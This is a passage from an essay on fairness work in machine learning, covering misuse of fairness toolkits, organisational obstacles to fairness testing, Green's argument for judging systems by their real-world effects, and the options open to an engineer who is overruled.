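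Tools can also make a biased system look acceptable. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. With enough measures, almost any system will pass one. A team can avoid this by choosing its measure before it sees the results. It should also check that the toolkit is still maintained. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) found that developers were actively maintaining only 20 of 62 open-source fairness projects.

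Some newer tools are for people who aren't engineers. For *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one with human resources experts and tested it with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Most participants correctly identified the group that a system disadvantaged most. This suggests that stakeholders can help examine a system as well as discuss their values. But identifying the worst-off group is easier than choosing between equal error rates and calibration, and Verheyden and colleagues want such tools to check users' understanding before those users make higher-stakes decisions.

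Knowledge seems to matter more than exhortation, as it did in Cowgill's experiment with programmers. In more than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, even people assigned to this work often lacked the training for it.

### Obstacles inside organisations

Even trained engineers may get no time for this work. Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Only 21 per cent of those surveyed said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36 per cent said it gave none. Most interviewees said their company didn't generally reward them for working on fairness, and they often did it in their own time.

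Many teams learned about serious problems from customers or the press. "You'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online," one engineer said. Among people whose teams had found no problems, 80 per cent suspected that some existed. Holstein and colleagues had deliberately approached teams with bad publicity, so the interviewees probably cared about fairness more than most of their peers did.

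Those answers are now seven years old. Large companies have since created specialist jobs and regular procedures for testing fairness, according to Deng and colleagues. But more than 120 of the 161 studies still report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development.

University researchers face fewer commercial pressures but do little better. When Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research, all of them thought it was important to consider these consequences, but none did so proactively. Eighteen had already worked on something that had unintended consequences. One had released a demonstration that few people were expected to try, and the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail.

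Some of the researchers thought good intentions made harm unlikely. Others relied on their university's ethics board, which protects study participants but doesn't assess later effects on society. PhD students expected their supervisors to spot problems, while several professors assumed students had learned to do so in ethics courses.

Companies can divide responsibility in the same way. In the admissions example, one firm might supply a component that scores essays, another might build it into ranking software, and the university would set the cut-off. Each could truthfully say that it didn't reject any applicant by itself. Widder and Nafus found that engineers often regarded ethical work as a job for the next or previous person in the supply chain, or left it to low-status staff. They criticise checklists that assume one person can see and control the whole system.

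They suggest holding people accountable for what they can see from their position and for what they pass on to others. The essay firm could tell its customers which groups of writers it had tested its system on. The ranking firm could refuse components that come without such test results, and the university could test the combined system on its own applicants.

Small changes to a team's routine can also help. The information scientist Katie Shilton uses the term "values levers" for everyday activities that get designers talking about values and treating them as requirements. She studied a laboratory that built phone software for collecting data about people's daily lives. When the designers tried it on themselves, privacy became a more concrete concern. The admissions team could similarly enter their own school records and read the rejection letters they get back. This needs no budget or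 change of philosophy. However, Shilton's evidence comes from one laboratory, whose members were probably more receptive than a team facing a deadline. Corrêa and colleagues quote a developer at a Finnish health start-up who described the job differently: "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule."

### Judging a system by its effects

A team could fill in every row of its table and still build something that helps nobody. Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, ran into this problem early in his career. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026), an interview by Hendrix, he recalls working on software for the city of Memphis that predicted which neglected properties needed investment. Data on the condition of each house was hard to get. The software stopped working soon after the team handed it over, because the city couldn't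 afford to maintain it. The city also didn't have the money to repair or demolish the houses the model identified.

No measure of accuracy or fairness would have revealed these problems. In *Algorithmic Realism*, Green argues that data scientists should judge a system by what it does in the world, and sets out a longer workflow for building one. He contrasts this approach with "algorithmic formalism", his term for the usual way of teaching and practising data science. He later found that tools that scored well on accuracy and fairness could fail because their intended users misunderstood the output or didn't want it. Amsterdam's Smart Check also supports his argument, since it did well on old applications but disappointed in the pilot.

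The approach has limits. A team has to decide whether to launch a system before it can observe the effects, so it still needs measures of accuracy and fairness to predict them. It also has to decide which effects are good. Green's subtitle refers to practices "to promote social justice", but people disagree about what justice requires. A council that wanted to sell the neglected houses and cut taxes could study the effects as carefully as one that wanted to renovate the houses.

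The main reason for leaving political choices to people with public or managerial authority is that they can be held accountable. Voters can't remove a contractor who set a threshold the way they can remove a mayor. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that he didn't want his models to repeat the past, but asked, "am I in the position to define the future for society or not?" An engineer who secretly adjusts a model to make it fairer takes the decision away from the people responsible for it, and a colleague with opposite politics could do the same.

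An official can't make a choice that nobody has told her about. A mayor who approves "a model to find neglected properties" hasn't decided whether to favour the most damaged houses or the streets where repairs would raise prices most. By the time she sees the software, the engineers may have decided for her. Managers have a weaker claim to authority than elected officials, because they usually answer to owners rather than to the people a system affects.

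The two positions are compatible if engineers take responsibility for finding and explaining the likely effects, and someone accountable chooses between those effects within the law. Green's argument gives a strong reason to measure what happened to the houses in Memphis, but it doesn't give data scientists the right to decide what should be done with them.

### When an engineer is overruled

An engineer who loses an argument should first find out who made the decision and what they knew. If the governors read the estimates and voted against an allowance for poorly funded schools, they used their authority properly, and the engineer can reasonably build the model despite disagreeing. The situation is different if a manager never showed the governors the estimates, or asked the engineer to hide a bad test result.

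Evidence helps in either case. One of Holstein's interviewees said it would be much easier to get colleagues to accept a problem if he could show them a hundred examples of it. The engineer can collect cases, estimate the cost of the cheapest fix, and send a short memo explaining who will be harmed. The memo should ask for a named decision-maker and a review date. Even if nothing changes, the memo will make it harder to claim later that nobody knew about the problem.

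If that fails, the options become riskier. Padiyath and colleagues list talking to colleagues, management or human resources, refusing to work on the project, and telling people outside the organisation. Refusing may only pass the work to someone less careful, so it is more effective when several people do it together. Some people can't risk refusing, particularly if their visa depends on the job.

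Objecting internally isn't always enough. According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at Volkswagen raised objections with management but didn't take them to the authorities. By 2018 the scandal had cost the company $30 billion, and the extra pollution had caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States. Collier and Burke, by contrast, took their complaint about St George's to an outside body. Anyone considering an outside complaint should get independent legal advice first, because protection for whistleblowers depends on the country, what they disclose and whom they tell.

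Employers can make it less risky to object by giving staff access to someone outside the project who can delay a launch. In Padiyath and colleagues' survey, people who had noticed an ethical problem at work were somewhat more likely to have acted on it if they believed workplaces respond to such concerns. The survey can't show whether that belief encouraged them to act or whether they came to believe it because someone had listened.
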